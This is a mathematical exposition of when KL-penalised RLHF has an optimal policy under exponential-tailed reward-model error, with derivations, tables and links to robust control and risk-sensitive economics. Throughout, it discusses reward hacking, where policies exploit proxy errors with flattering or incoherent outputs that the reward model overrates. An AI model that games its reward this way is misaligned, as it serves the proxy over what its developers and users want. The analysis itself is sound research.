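# Exponential-Tailed Reward Error and the Critical KL Penalty Coefficient

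## What is being optimised, and what is an exponential tail?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of quality. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from their choices to score outputs, and further training adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Because the score is only an estimate of what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty coefficient, β, sets the size of this penalty. How small β can be depends on the errors in the score, particularly on how rare very large errors are. If the probability of large errors falls exponentially with their size, β has a critical value below which the optimisation problem has no best solution.

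### Proxy reward, true value and error

A policy here is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each text that could follow. The base policy, π₀, is the policy before optimisation. In RLHF, it is typically a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

The score that training raises is the proxy reward, U. The thing the designer wants, as far as one number can express it, is the true value, V. The gap between them is the error, X, so that

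U = V + X.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward this way in *Catastrophic Goodhart* to study when optimising U also raises V. The equation assumes nothing, because X is defined as U − V. The substantive assumptions concern how often X is large and whether it depends on V. U, V and X are random variables when the output is sampled from the base policy π₀, and "the distribution of the error" always means the distribution of X under π₀.

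In an early experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one test the reward was the log odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. They observed that optimising this score without any constraint would lead to incoherent continuations. A gushing but incoherent continuation has a high U and a low V, so X is large and positive. X can also be negative, when the classifier underrates a good continuation, but optimisation moves probability away from those outputs. The important part here is the right-hand tail of X, which contains the outputs that the proxy overrates most.

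### KL divergence and the price of a nat

The penalty needs a measure of how far a new policy π has moved from π₀. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is the average log ratio of new to base probability, with the average taken over outputs of the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

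Suppose there are only two possible answers, a plain one and a flattering one, and the base policy gives the flattering answer 1% of the time. A new policy gives it 10% of the time. Then

KL = 0.90 × log(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

A policy that always flatters is much further away, at log(100) ≈ 4.6 nats. That second figure is an instance of a general rule: if some event has probability p under the base policy, the least divergence at which a policy can make it certain is log(1/p) nats. So rarity under the base policy translates directly into cost. (The order of the two policies matters. Swap them in the first calculation and the result is 0.071 nats instead of 0.144.)

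Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

the expected proxy reward minus β times the divergence. The reason for the penalty, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that a policy which drifts too far from the base can raise its score by exploiting the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model instead of by giving better answers. Staying close keeps the outputs in the range where, as Ziegler and colleagues put it, the reward is valid.

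β is easiest to read as the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats the penalty as a deduction for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the starting policy. If the flattering answer scores 1 and the plain answer 0, moving from 1% flattery to 10% raises expected reward by 0.09 and adds a penalty of 0.144β. The move therefore lowers the objective at β = 1 and raises it at β = 0.5, though not quite by the maximum possible.

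To get the best policy, we multiply the base probability of each output by exp(U/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this in a few lines. In the example, this multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(1/β), which gives the following optimum for each value of β.

| β | Best share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
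| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

In the two-outcome example, lowering the KL penalty coefficient β makes the optimal policy flatter more, and an optimal policy exists for every positive β. Dymetman's formula requires the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy to be finite. This condition always holds when there are finitely many outcomes or the reward has an upper limit. When the reward has no upper limit, the condition can fail, and the formula then doesn't give an optimal policy.

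Use of the KL penalty varies in practice. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence, such as 8 nats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL distance to a reference policy. Some recent large-scale training omits it, particularly training for long chains of reasoning. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to such cases and fairly criticises the penalty for limiting the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy.

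### Exponential tails

The error X has an exponential tail if, for all large x,

P(X > x) = C·exp(−λx)

for some constants C and λ, both positive. The constant λ is the tail rate. A larger λ means rarer extremes: each further 1/λ of error cuts the probability by a factor of e, about 2.7. Note that 1/λ is an amount of reward. So is β, since a nat is a pure number, and this is why it makes sense to compare the two.

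Exponential tails have a property called memorylessness. Given that the error already exceeds some large level s, the probability that it exceeds s by a further x is

P(X > s + x) / P(X > s) = exp(−λx),

and s has dropped out of the answer. The expected excess over s is therefore 1/λ, however large s is. An error that has passed 10 will on average overshoot by 1/λ, and an error that has passed 1,000 will overshoot by the same amount.

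For a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected excess by contrast shrinks as the level rises, from about 0.19 above a level of 5 to about 0.10 above a level of 10. For a power law, whose tail falls like x raised to a negative power, the excess grows. For example, Student's t-distribution with tail exponent 2 has a tail that falls roughly like 1/x², and its expected excess is about 10 above a level of 10 and about 20 above a level of 20.

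The difference shows up quickly in the probabilities. The Gaussian figures below come from *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008), written after a Goldman Sachs executive described several days of losses as 25-standard-deviation moves. The power law is the t-distribution just mentioned, for which *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the chance of exceeding 10 as 1 in 203. The remaining entries follow from the formulas.

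| x | Gaussian: P(X > x) | Exponential, λ = 1: P(X > x) | Power law, exponent 2: P(X > x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻² |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

The log(1/p) rule converts the last row into nats. Making an error above 20 certain would take about 204 nats under the Gaussian, 20 under the exponential and fewer than 7 under the power law. As x grows, the number of nats needed grows like x²/2 for the Gaussian, linearly for the exponential and only logarithmically for the power law.

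The best policy, where one exists, reweights outputs by exp(U/β). We write θ for 1/β, the strength of the reweighting. If we consider only the error x, each output is weighted by exp(θx). This exponent rises linearly with x, while the exponent in an exponential tail falls linearly, so the result depends on whether the weight grows faster than large errors become rare.

For the Gaussian, the tail probability eventually shrinks faster than the boost grows, however large θ is. Even at θ = 10, where the boost at x = 20 is a factor of about 7 × 10⁸⁶, the tail probability times the boost is only 0.02, and it falls from there on. For the power law, the boost eventually dominates even when θ is small. At θ = 0.1 the product is only 0.009 at x = 20, but it passes 1 near x = 100 and then grows without limit. The exponential is the boundary case because its tail probability and the boost both have exponents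 that are linear in x. Their product is proportional to exp((θ − λ)x), which shrinks to zero if θ is below λ and grows without limit if θ is above it, so this is the only one of the three cases where the outcome depends on the size of β.

The 
standard term "light-tailed" covers both distributions whose exponential moments, the averages of exp(tX) for positive t, are all finite and distributions for which only some are, and the penalised objective treats the two quite differently. Kwa and colleagues use a common definition, on which a distribution is heavy-tailed if exp(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t, and light-tailed otherwise. A closely related definition instead asks whether the exponential moment is infinite for every positive t. An exponential tail with rate λ is light-tailed on either definition, because both quantities stay finite when t is below λ. For the exponential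 distribution itself, the average of exp(tX) is λ/(λ − t) when t is below λ and infinite from t = λ upwards, while for a Gaussian it is finite for every t.

Some results do distinguish exponential tails from lighter ones. One theorem of Kwa and colleagues about true value requires P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to shrink to zero as t grows. The theorem does not apply to an exponential tail, because memorylessness keeps that ratio at exp(−λ). The word "subexponential" can also cause confusion because it has two conflicting meanings. In the study of heavy tails, it describes tails that fall more slowly than any exponential, while in another branch of probability it describes tails that fall at least as fast as one.

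Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high expected reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence, so the penalised objective has no maximum for any positive β. Under Gaussian error, every positive β gives a well-defined optimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists making the optimisation problem well-posed among the purposes of the KL penalty, and with exponential-tailed error the penalty does this only if it is large enough. If the error has an exponential tail with rate λ, and adding V leaves this rate unchanged in U, then an optimal policy exists only when β exceeds 1/λ.

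## Why is there an optimal policy only when 1/β is below λ?

Rescaling the products π₀·exp(U/β) so that they add up to 1 means dividing by their total, and the total can be infinite. This total is the partition function,

Z(θ) = E₀[exp(θU)],

where E₀ is the average over outputs of the base policy and θ = 1/β is the tilt. Wherever Z(θ) is finite, the division gives the tilted distribution,

π_θ(y) = π₀(y)·exp(θU(y)) / Z(θ).

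When 1/β is below λ, Z(1/β) is finite and the tilted distribution is the unique optimal policy. When 1/β is λ or greater, Z(1/β) is infinite and the objective has no upper bound, so no optimal policy exists.

### The finite case

Start from the definition of the tilted distribution at θ = 1/β, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

U(y) = β·log Z(1/β) + β·log( π_θ(y) / π₀(y) ).

Apart from a constant, then, the reward of an output is β times the log ratio of its tilted probability to its base probability. Average both sides over the outputs of any policy π:

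E[U] = β·log Z(1/β) + β·E[ log(π_θ/π₀) ].

Now subtract the penalty, which is β·E[log(π/π₀)] with the same average. The terms in log π₀ cancel, and what remains is

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·log Z(1/β) − β·KL(π‖π_θ).

On the right-hand side, π appears only in the last term. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is at most β·log Z(1/β). The tilted distribution reaches that value, and every other policy falls short by β times its KL divergence from the tilted distribution.

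We can check this with the flattery example. At β = 0.5, Z is 0.99 + 0.01·e² ≈ 1.064, so the highest attainable value is 0.5·log(1.064) ≈ 0.0310, which the optimal policy reaches by flattering 6.9% of the time. The policy that flatters 10% of the time scores 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1445 ≈ 0.0278. The shortfall of 0.0032 is β times that policy's divergence from the optimal one, which is 0.0064 nats.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the same derivation and recommends viewing reward maximisation under a KL penalty as distribution matching, where the policy is steered towards π_θ. If training can reach only some policies, as with a neural network of fixed size, the best of these is the one with the least KL divergence from π_θ. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version for sequential decisions as a lemma, in which a policy's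 shortfall is β times the KL divergence between its distribution over whole trajectories and the optimal policy's, with later steps discounted.

The last term of the identity is never positive, so a policy's expected reward is at most β·log Z(1/β) + β·KL(π‖π₀). If Z is finite at even one positive tilt, any bound on the KL divergence from π₀ therefore also bounds expected reward from above.

### Tilting an exponential

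Suppose for now that every output has the same true value. V then adds the same constant to every policy's expected reward and makes no difference to which is best, so set it to zero and let U = X. Let the error follow the exponential distribution itself, with density λ·exp(−λx) for x ≥ 0. Multiplying this density by exp(θx) gives

λ·exp(−(λ − θ)x),

whose integral Z(θ) is the λ/(λ − θ) given earlier, provided θ is below λ. Dividing by it leaves the tilted density (λ − θ)·exp(−(λ − θ)x).

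The error is still exponential after tilting, but its rate drops from λ to λ − θ and its mean rises from 1/λ to 1/(λ − θ). With λ = 1, a penalty coefficient of 2 lowers the rate to 0.5 and raises the mean error to 2. A coefficient of 1.25 lowers the rate to 0.2 and raises the mean error to 5.

At θ = λ, the function under the integral no longer decays. It is the constant λ, so the area beneath it up to x is λx, which grows without limit. A tilted distribution would need a rate of zero, so it would have to spread probability evenly over an infinite half-line, which no probability distribution can do.

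The same cutoff applies to any error whose right tail is exponential with rate λ, whatever the rest of its distribution looks like. Over a bounded range of errors, exp(θx) is bounded, so that range contributes a finite amount to the average. Large negative errors contribute almost nothing. Only the right tail can make Z infinite, and the calculation above already covers that tail.

### The infinite case

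When Z is infinite, the formula for the optimum does not define a policy, but showing that no optimum exists takes a further argument, which starts by capping the reward. Let U_c be the smaller of U and c, and let Z_c be the average of exp(U_c/β) under the base policy. Z_c is finite because exp(U_c/β) is at most exp(c/β), so the identity applies to the capped reward. The policy π_c, proportional to π₀·exp(U_c/β), therefore scores β·log Z_c on the capped objective.

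On the original objective, π_c scores at least β·log Z_c, because U is never below U_c and the penalty is the same in both objectives. As the cap c rises, exp(U_c/β) increases to exp(U/β) at every output, so the average Z_c increases to Z, which is infinite. The score β·log Z_c therefore grows without bound, and so does the original objective. Each π_c is a valid candidate because it raises no output's base probability by more than a factor of exp(c/β)/Z_c, so its expected reward and divergence are both finite as long as the base policy's expected reward is.

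This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the tail, so it also covers power laws at every positive β. For the exponential distribution, we can calculate how fast the objective grows as the cap c rises. At β = 1/λ, the capped partition function is Z_c = 1 + λc, and the guaranteed score grows only logarithmically with the cap. With λ = 1, caps of 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 give guaranteed scores of 2.4, 6.9 and 13.8. For β below 1/λ, the score grows roughly linearly, by about 1 − βλ per unit of c. At β = 0.5, the same caps give 5.3, 500 and 500,000.

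### What the next nat buys

A second proof does not use Z. It finds the minimum KL divergence needed to reach a given expected proxy reward. This gives the reward–KL frontier, the highest expected proxy reward attainable at each KL divergence.

Fix a target m for the mean error, with m at least 1/λ, the mean under the base policy. Let π_m be the tilted distribution with that mean, so that its error is exponential with rate 1/m. For any other policy π with the same mean,

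KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π_m) + E[ log(π_m/π₀) ],

where the average is over outputs of π. The log ratio inside it is −ln(λm) + (λ − 1/m)x, a straight line in x. Its average depends on π only through the mean, and it equals λm − 1 − ln(λm) for every policy with mean m. So the cheapest such policy is the one that makes the first term zero, π_m itself, and it costs

KL = λm − 1 − ln(λm).

Dymetman proves the general fact behind this step: among all distributions with a given mean reward, the tilted one is closest to the base. Substituting the cost into the objective gives

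m − β·KL = (1 − βλ)·m + β·(1 + ln(λm)).

Whether the objective has a maximum depends on the sign of 1 − βλ. If β is above 1/λ, the linear term decreases with m while the logarithmic term increases more slowly, so the objective has a maximum at m = 1/(λ − 1/β). If β is below 1/λ, both terms grow without bound. If β = 1/λ, the linear term vanishes, but the logarithmic term still grows without bound. The table shows the three cases for λ = 1.

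| Mean error m | KL divergence (nats) | Objective, β = 1.25 | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.39 | 2.01 | 2.61 | 3.09 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 1.63 | 3.30 | 4.64 |
| 100 | 94.4 | −18.0 | 5.61 | 24.5 |
| 1,000 | 992 | −240 | 7.91 | 206 |

The slope of the frontier, which is the extra reward gained from one more nat of divergence, explains the pattern. For the exponential, the slope is m/(λm − 1), where m is the mean error. At λ = 1, it is 2 when m is 2, 1.25 when m is 5, and about 1.01 when m is 100. It keeps falling towards 1/λ but never reaches it. Each nat carries a penalty of β, so the optimum lies where the slope has fallen to β. This happens only if β is above 1/λ. When β is below 1/λ, another nat always adds more reward than penalty, even after a million nats. At β = 1/λ, each nat still adds a small net gain, roughly 1/λ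 divided by the number of nats so far, so the total gain grows like a logarithm, without bound.

With Gaussian error, by contrast, the gain in reward is σ·√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation. Its slope, σ/√(2·KL), falls to zero as KL grows, so for any positive penalty coefficient β, further increases in KL eventually add less reward than the penalty subtracts.

### Putting true value back

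When V varies and is independent of X, the partition function splits into a product:

E₀[exp(θU)] = E₀[exp(θV)] · E₀[exp(θX)].

Since both factors are positive, Z is finite exactly when both factors are finite, and the smaller of the two tail rates sets the threshold for U. If V is Gaussian or has an upper limit, its factor is finite at every tilt, so the error's rate λ sets the threshold. If V is exponential with rate 0.5 and X is exponential with rate 1, β has to exceed 2, although the error alone would permit any β above 1. As β falls towards 2, the tilted mean of V grows without limit while that of X stays below 2. An optimal policy can therefore fail to exist even when errors do not dominate. If the error depends on V, the tail of the sum need not match the tail of either part, because large errors can occur mainly on outputs of very low value.

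If the error's rate λ is smaller than V's, or V has no exponential tail, the threshold for β is the critical coefficient, βc = 1/λ. At β = βc, an exactly exponential tail gives no optimal policy, but an additional power-law factor in the tail can keep Z finite.

### Earlier encounters in economics and control

Economists and control engineers encountered this limit well before anyone trained a language model on human feedback, usually while minimising rather than maximising.

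Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed multiplier preferences for a decision maker who has a probability model but doubts it. The decision maker values a plan by its expected payoff under the worst alternative model, with alternatives penalised more the further they lie from the original. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) analyses this as minimising expected payoff plus a coefficient times the divergence from the original model. If the payoff is −U and the coefficient (written λ in that paper) is β, the minimum is the negative of the maximum sought in RLHF.

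Their Proposition 5 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for that minimum to be above −∞. For KL divergence, in the notation used here, the condition is that Z(1/β) is finite. The minimum is then −β·log Z(1/β), and the tilted distribution attains it. A paper about bank portfolios had therefore published the existence condition for KL-penalised training by 2013. The same paper also proves a counterpart of Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy tails. If the exponential average is infinite at every tilt, the worst expected payoff within any positive divergence of the original model, however small, is −∞. The proof resembles the capping argument. It cuts the distribution off on both sides, tilts what is left, and moves the cutoff outwards.

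Breuer and Csiszár also describe the frontier geometrically. A line from the point k units below the origin, tangent to the graph of the log-partition function K(θ) = log Z(θ) at some θ > 0, has slope equal to the highest expected reward attainable at divergence k. For the exponential, K(θ) = −ln(1 − θ/λ), which goes to infinity as θ approaches λ. As k increases, the point of tangency moves right and the line gets steeper, but θ always stays below λ.

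Proposition 5 covers many divergences besides KL, and it shows that the critical value of β comes from combining an exponential tail with the usual KL penalty. If the penalty is instead a chi-squared divergence, half the average squared deviation of π/π₀ from 1, the proposition requires only that large rewards have a finite mean square. An exponential tail satisfies this, so every positive coefficient gives a finite maximum. If the penalty is the KL divergence in the other order, KL(π₀‖π), no coefficient is large enough to give a finite maximum when the reward has no upper limit, because moving a small share ε of the probability to outputs with ever higher rewards increases the divergence by at most −log(1 − ε), no matter how rare those outputs are.

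The economists' dynamic models also have a lower limit on the penalty. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) describe a continuous-time game between a decision maker and a malevolent opponent who distorts the model and is penalized for the distortion. They call a penalty coefficient admissible if the decision maker can keep the objective above −∞, so any coefficient larger than an admissible one is also admissible. Some of their results, including one that matches each penalty to a fixed limit on divergence, apply only above the greatest lower bound of the admissible values. For a single decision with an exponential-tailed loss of rate λ, that bound is 1/λ.

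Risk-sensitive control minimises an effective cost, (1/θ)·log E[exp(θC)], where C is a random cost and a larger θ means a stronger aversion to risk. By the identity above, this equals the largest possible value of expected cost minus 1/θ times a KL divergence. *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2025), lecture notes based on work by Whittle, gives a simple example in which a controller moves an object towards a target while Gaussian noise of variance Σ pushes it off course. The cost includes S/2 times the square of the final miss. The square of a Gaussian variable has an exponential tail, apart from a power-law factor. The tail's rate here is 1/(SΣ), and the effective cost is finite only if θ is below this rate.

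The notes use the term "neurotic breakdown" for the point at which the decision maker's pessimism overrides all known statistics, and "euphoria" for the optimistic counterpart. They place the breakdown at the θ where their formula for the best control becomes infinite, but the exponential average already diverges at a smaller θ. A policy trained to maximise an unbounded reward with too small a KL penalty corresponds to the euphoric case. By 2000, *Conditions for no breakdown and bellman equations of risk-sensitive control* (Bensoussan and Nagai, 2000) could take as known that the criterion may be infinite and that the risk parameter therefore cannot be arbitrary.

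### How recent papers avoid the case

Several theoretical papers from 2026 use the tilted distribution without encountering the threshold, because their assumptions keep Z finite. The most common assumption is a finite set of outputs. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study reward hacking in which a surrogate judge badly overrates a few rare outputs. Their outputs are token sequences of bounded length over a finite vocabulary, and they assume that training ends exactly at the tilted distribution. Tomihari and Sato (2026) also fix the length in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. Their reward is the model's own log-probability of an output, which is never above zero, so Z would stay finite even if outputs could be arbitrarily long. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*,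 optimal values lie between zero and a finite bound.

Other papers require the reward to have an upper limit. Dymetman does so in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, where the requirement always holds if every answer scores 0 or 1. It excludes more in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), where the reward is a polynomial in the input u, a Gaussian variable that can take any real value. Without the limit, a reward of a·u² with positive a would have an exponential-type tail of rate 1/(2a), and Z would be finite only for β above 2a. A cubic reward would make Z infinite for every β.

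These assumptions are reasonable for the papers' purposes, and a language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs. But an upper limit on the reward only guarantees that an optimum exists. If β is below 1/λ, the limit also largely determines how far the optimum is from the reference policy. In the capped exponential, for example, raising the cap by one unit raises the best attainable score by about 1 − βλ, however high the cap already is.

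## How fast do proxy reward and KL divergence grow near the threshold?

With exponential error and constant true value, the optimal policy has a mean error of 1/(λ − θ), which is also its expected proxy reward. Writing θ as 1/β and λ as 1/βc turns this into

mean = β·βc/(β − βc) = βc + βc²/(β − βc).

On the right, βc is the mean under the base policy, and the other term is what optimisation adds. That gain is inversely proportional to the gap between β and βc, so halving the gap doubles it. The frontier formula gives the matching divergence,

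KL = βc/(β − βc) − ln( β/(β − βc) ).

The table below is for λ = 1, so βc = 1. The last column is the maximum of the penalised objective, β·log Z.

| β | Mean proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.006 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.39 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.15 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.6 | 2.64 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 95 | 4.66 |

Lowering β from 10 to 2 cuts the penalty coefficient by 80% but adds less than one unit of mean reward and about a third of a nat of KL divergence. Lowering it from 1.1 to 1.01 cuts the coefficient by only 8% but adds 90 units of mean reward and 88 nats. The increases differ so much because the mean reward is the reciprocal of the decay rate that remains after tilting. In the first case that rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the mean less than doubles. In the second it falls from 0.091 to 0.0099, so the mean rises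 ninefold.

The KL divergence at first grows more slowly than the reward. While the reward gain is small compared with βc, the divergence is roughly half the square of gain/βc, which is why it is close to zero for the policy at β = 10. Once the gain is large, the divergence grows almost in proportion to it.

The objective changes little as proxy reward and KL divergence grow. Between β = 1.1 and β = 1.01 it rises by only 2, because the penalty cancels most of the added reward. At β = 1.01, the proxy reward is 101 and the penalty is 96.3. The objective is also very flat around its maximum. A policy whose error is exponential with either half or 1.75 times the optimal mean scores only about 0.19β below the maximum. At β = 1.01, policies with mean errors of 50 and 177 therefore both score within about 0.2 of the optimum, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum or fluctuates around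 it could end at either.

### How far away is 95 nats?

Soft best-of-N draws N outputs from the base policy and returns one of them, chosen with probability proportional to exp(θU). If Z is finite, its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) show in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that its divergence from the base policy is at most that of the tilted distribution. The divergence also cannot exceed log N, so reaching 7.6 nats, the figure for β = 1.1, takes at least 2,000 draws per answer, and reaching 95 nats, the figure for β = 1.01, takes more than 10⁴¹.

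The same paper studies an estimate of KL divergence that equals log N minus the entropy of the sampled outputs' weights exp(θU), rescaled to add up to 1. On average, the estimate exceeds the tilted distribution's true divergence by at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, at any sample size. Earlier guarantees for such estimates typically required bounded weights or finite higher moments. Exponential error violates both conditions when β is at or below 2βc, because the average of exp(2θX) is then infinite, so the new bound is useful here. However, it doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true divergence. The estimate cannot exceed log N, which is 6.9 nats for a thousand draws, so with that many draws it must understate the divergence in the last two rows of the table.

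### Variance as sensitivity

The derivatives of the log-partition function K explain why the growth is so uneven. Differentiating K(θ) = log Z(θ) once gives

K′(θ) = E₀[U·exp(θU)] / Z(θ),

which is the mean of U under the tilted distribution. Differentiating again gives the mean of U² minus the square of the mean of U, which is the tilted variance. The variance of the reward is therefore the rate at which its mean rises with θ. This holds for any reward, at any tilt strictly inside the range where Z is finite.

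For the exponential, K(θ) = −ln(1 − θ/λ), so

K′(θ) = 1/(λ − θ) and K″(θ) = 1/(λ − θ)².

The variance is the square of the mean. It is 4 at β = 2, 121 at β = 1.1 and 10,201 at β = 1.01. The mean becomes more sensitive to further tilting as it grows, and this feedback is strong enough to make it diverge at a finite tilt.

Whether that happens depends on how quickly the variance grows with the mean. Volkov (2026), in *Sharp Simultaneous Asymptotic Expansions for Sample-Mean Operators from Natural Exponential Families*, a paper on approximation theory, writes the variance as a function V(u) of the mean u (V here is not true value). The tilt needed to raise the mean from a to b is then the integral of 1/V(u) from a to b. With V(u) = u², the integral is 1/a − 1/b. At λ = 1, raising the mean from 1 to 2 takes a tilt of 0.5, while raising it from 11 to 101 takes only 0.08. From 101, a further 0.0099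 would be enough to reach any mean. Raising the mean from the base policy's value of 1 to infinity takes a total tilt of exactly 1, which is λ.

A Gaussian has the same variance at every tilt θ, so each extra unit of mean needs the same extra tilt, and θ has no upper limit. For a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, the variance equals the mean. The mean therefore grows exponentially with θ, and raising it from a to b takes a tilt of ln(b/a), which also has no upper limit.

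Developers set β, not θ. In terms of β, the mean changes at a rate of −(mean/β)², which for λ = 1 is −1 at β = 2, −100 at β = 1.1 and −10,000 at β = 1.01. Consider what happens if β turns out 1% lower than intended:

| Intended β | Actual β | Intended mean | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.089 | 11 | 12.2 |
| 1.01 | 0.9999 | 101 | no optimal policy |

An error in the estimated tail rate has the same effect. If λ is 0.99 when the developer believes it is 1, the critical coefficient is 1.0101, so β = 1.01 is too low. A developer who wants β just above the threshold therefore has to estimate βc with an error smaller than the intended gap.

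The KL divergence is sensitive in the same way. It equals θK′(θ) − K(θ), and its derivative is θK″(θ), or θ times the variance, because the two K′ terms cancel. Phan and colleagues prove this assuming that Z is finite at every tilt, which rules out exponential error. But the calculation only requires Z to be finite in a small interval around the given tilt, and this holds for every θ below λ. So as β approaches βc, reward and divergence both accelerate, with the divergence rising θ times as fast as the reward.

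The variance also measures how much the error differs between individual outputs. Since the tilted error is still exponential, its standard deviation equals its mean at every β. At β = 1.01 the mean error is 101, but half the outputs have an error below 70. About 1% have an error below 1, compared with 63% under the base policy. Optimisation stretches the whole distribution of errors by a common factor, rather than leaving most outputs unchanged and adding a separate cluster of extreme ones.

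### Other errors with the same threshold

The gamma distribution generalises the exponential. Its density is proportional to x^(k−1)·exp(−λx) for positive x, where the shape k is any positive number and k = 1 gives the exponential. When k is a whole number, a gamma variable is the sum of k independent exponential variables with rate λ, so it could describe the error of an answer in k parts whose errors add up.

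Tilting again replaces λ by λ − θ and leaves k alone. The partition function is (λ/(λ − θ))^k, so K is k times the K of the exponential. The mean, the variance and the KL divergence are all built from K, and they all pick up the same factor:

mean = k·β·βc/(β − βc).

With k = 3 and λ = 1, the optimal policy at β = 1.1 has a mean error of 33 and a divergence of 22.8 nats. With k = ½, which corresponds to a squared Gaussian error, the mean error is 5.5 and the divergence is 3.8 nats. The threshold is 1/λ for every k.

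An exponential tail can be hard to see when k is large. Under the base policy, a gamma error with k = 100 and λ = 1 has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and its histogram looks much like a bell curve. For comparison, a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation has a tilted mean of 100 + 100θ.

| β | Mean error, gamma with k = 100 | Mean error, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 111 | 110 |
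| 2 | 200 | 150 |
| 1.1 | 1,100 | 191 |

At β = 10 the two are nearly indistinguishable, and the gamma's behaviour there shows no sign of a critical value at β = 1.

Suppose instead that only a few outputs have the exponential tail: 99% of the base policy's outputs have no error, and the other 1% have exponential errors with λ = 1. The partition function is then 0.99 + 0.01/(1 − θ), which still diverges at θ = 1. Under the optimal policy, the mean error is 0.34 at β = 1.2 and 1.1 at β = 1.1, compared with 6 and 11 for the pure exponential. It rises to 51 at β = 1.01 and 911 at β = 1.001.

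Tilting makes the flawed outputs both worse and more common, and the two effects multiply. The flawed outputs' share is 10% at β = 1.1, 50% at β = 1.01 and 91% at β = 1.001. Once they dominate, the mean follows the pure exponential's law. The tail's initial share affects only how close β must get to βc before this happens, which is roughly when the relative gap between them has shrunk to that share. When flaws are rarer, the mean therefore rises later and more abruptly, with less warning at moderate β.

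### In what sense is this a phase transition?

In statistical mechanics, a phase transition is a point at which the logarithm of the partition function stops being analytic in temperature, meaning that no power series around the point reproduces it. Breuer and Csiszár relate their version of the tilting problem to the physics by matching the payoff to energy and θ to inverse temperature, so β corresponds to temperature. Reward corresponds to energy with its sign reversed, because physical systems favour low energy while training favours high reward.

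By that definition, βc is a transition point. Log Z is analytic when β is above βc, as Volkov notes for exponential families, and infinite when β is at or below βc. As β falls toward βc, the mean reward rises continuously and diverges like 1/(β − βc), rather than jumping from one finite value to another as the density of water does when it boils. The reward's variance diverges like 1/(β − βc)². Physicists see similar diverging fluctuations near critical points, which partly justifies the name "critical coefficient".

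The KL divergence goes to infinity along with the proxy reward, whereas under the power-law error in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, the reward can be arbitrarily high while the divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

The analogy with phase transitions has limits. Ice and water are both stable, one on each side of the melting point, but below βc there is no optimal policy. Singularities in ordinary matter also appear only in the idealised limit of infinitely many particles, whereas this one requires only that the reward be unbounded. Capping the reward smooths out the transition.

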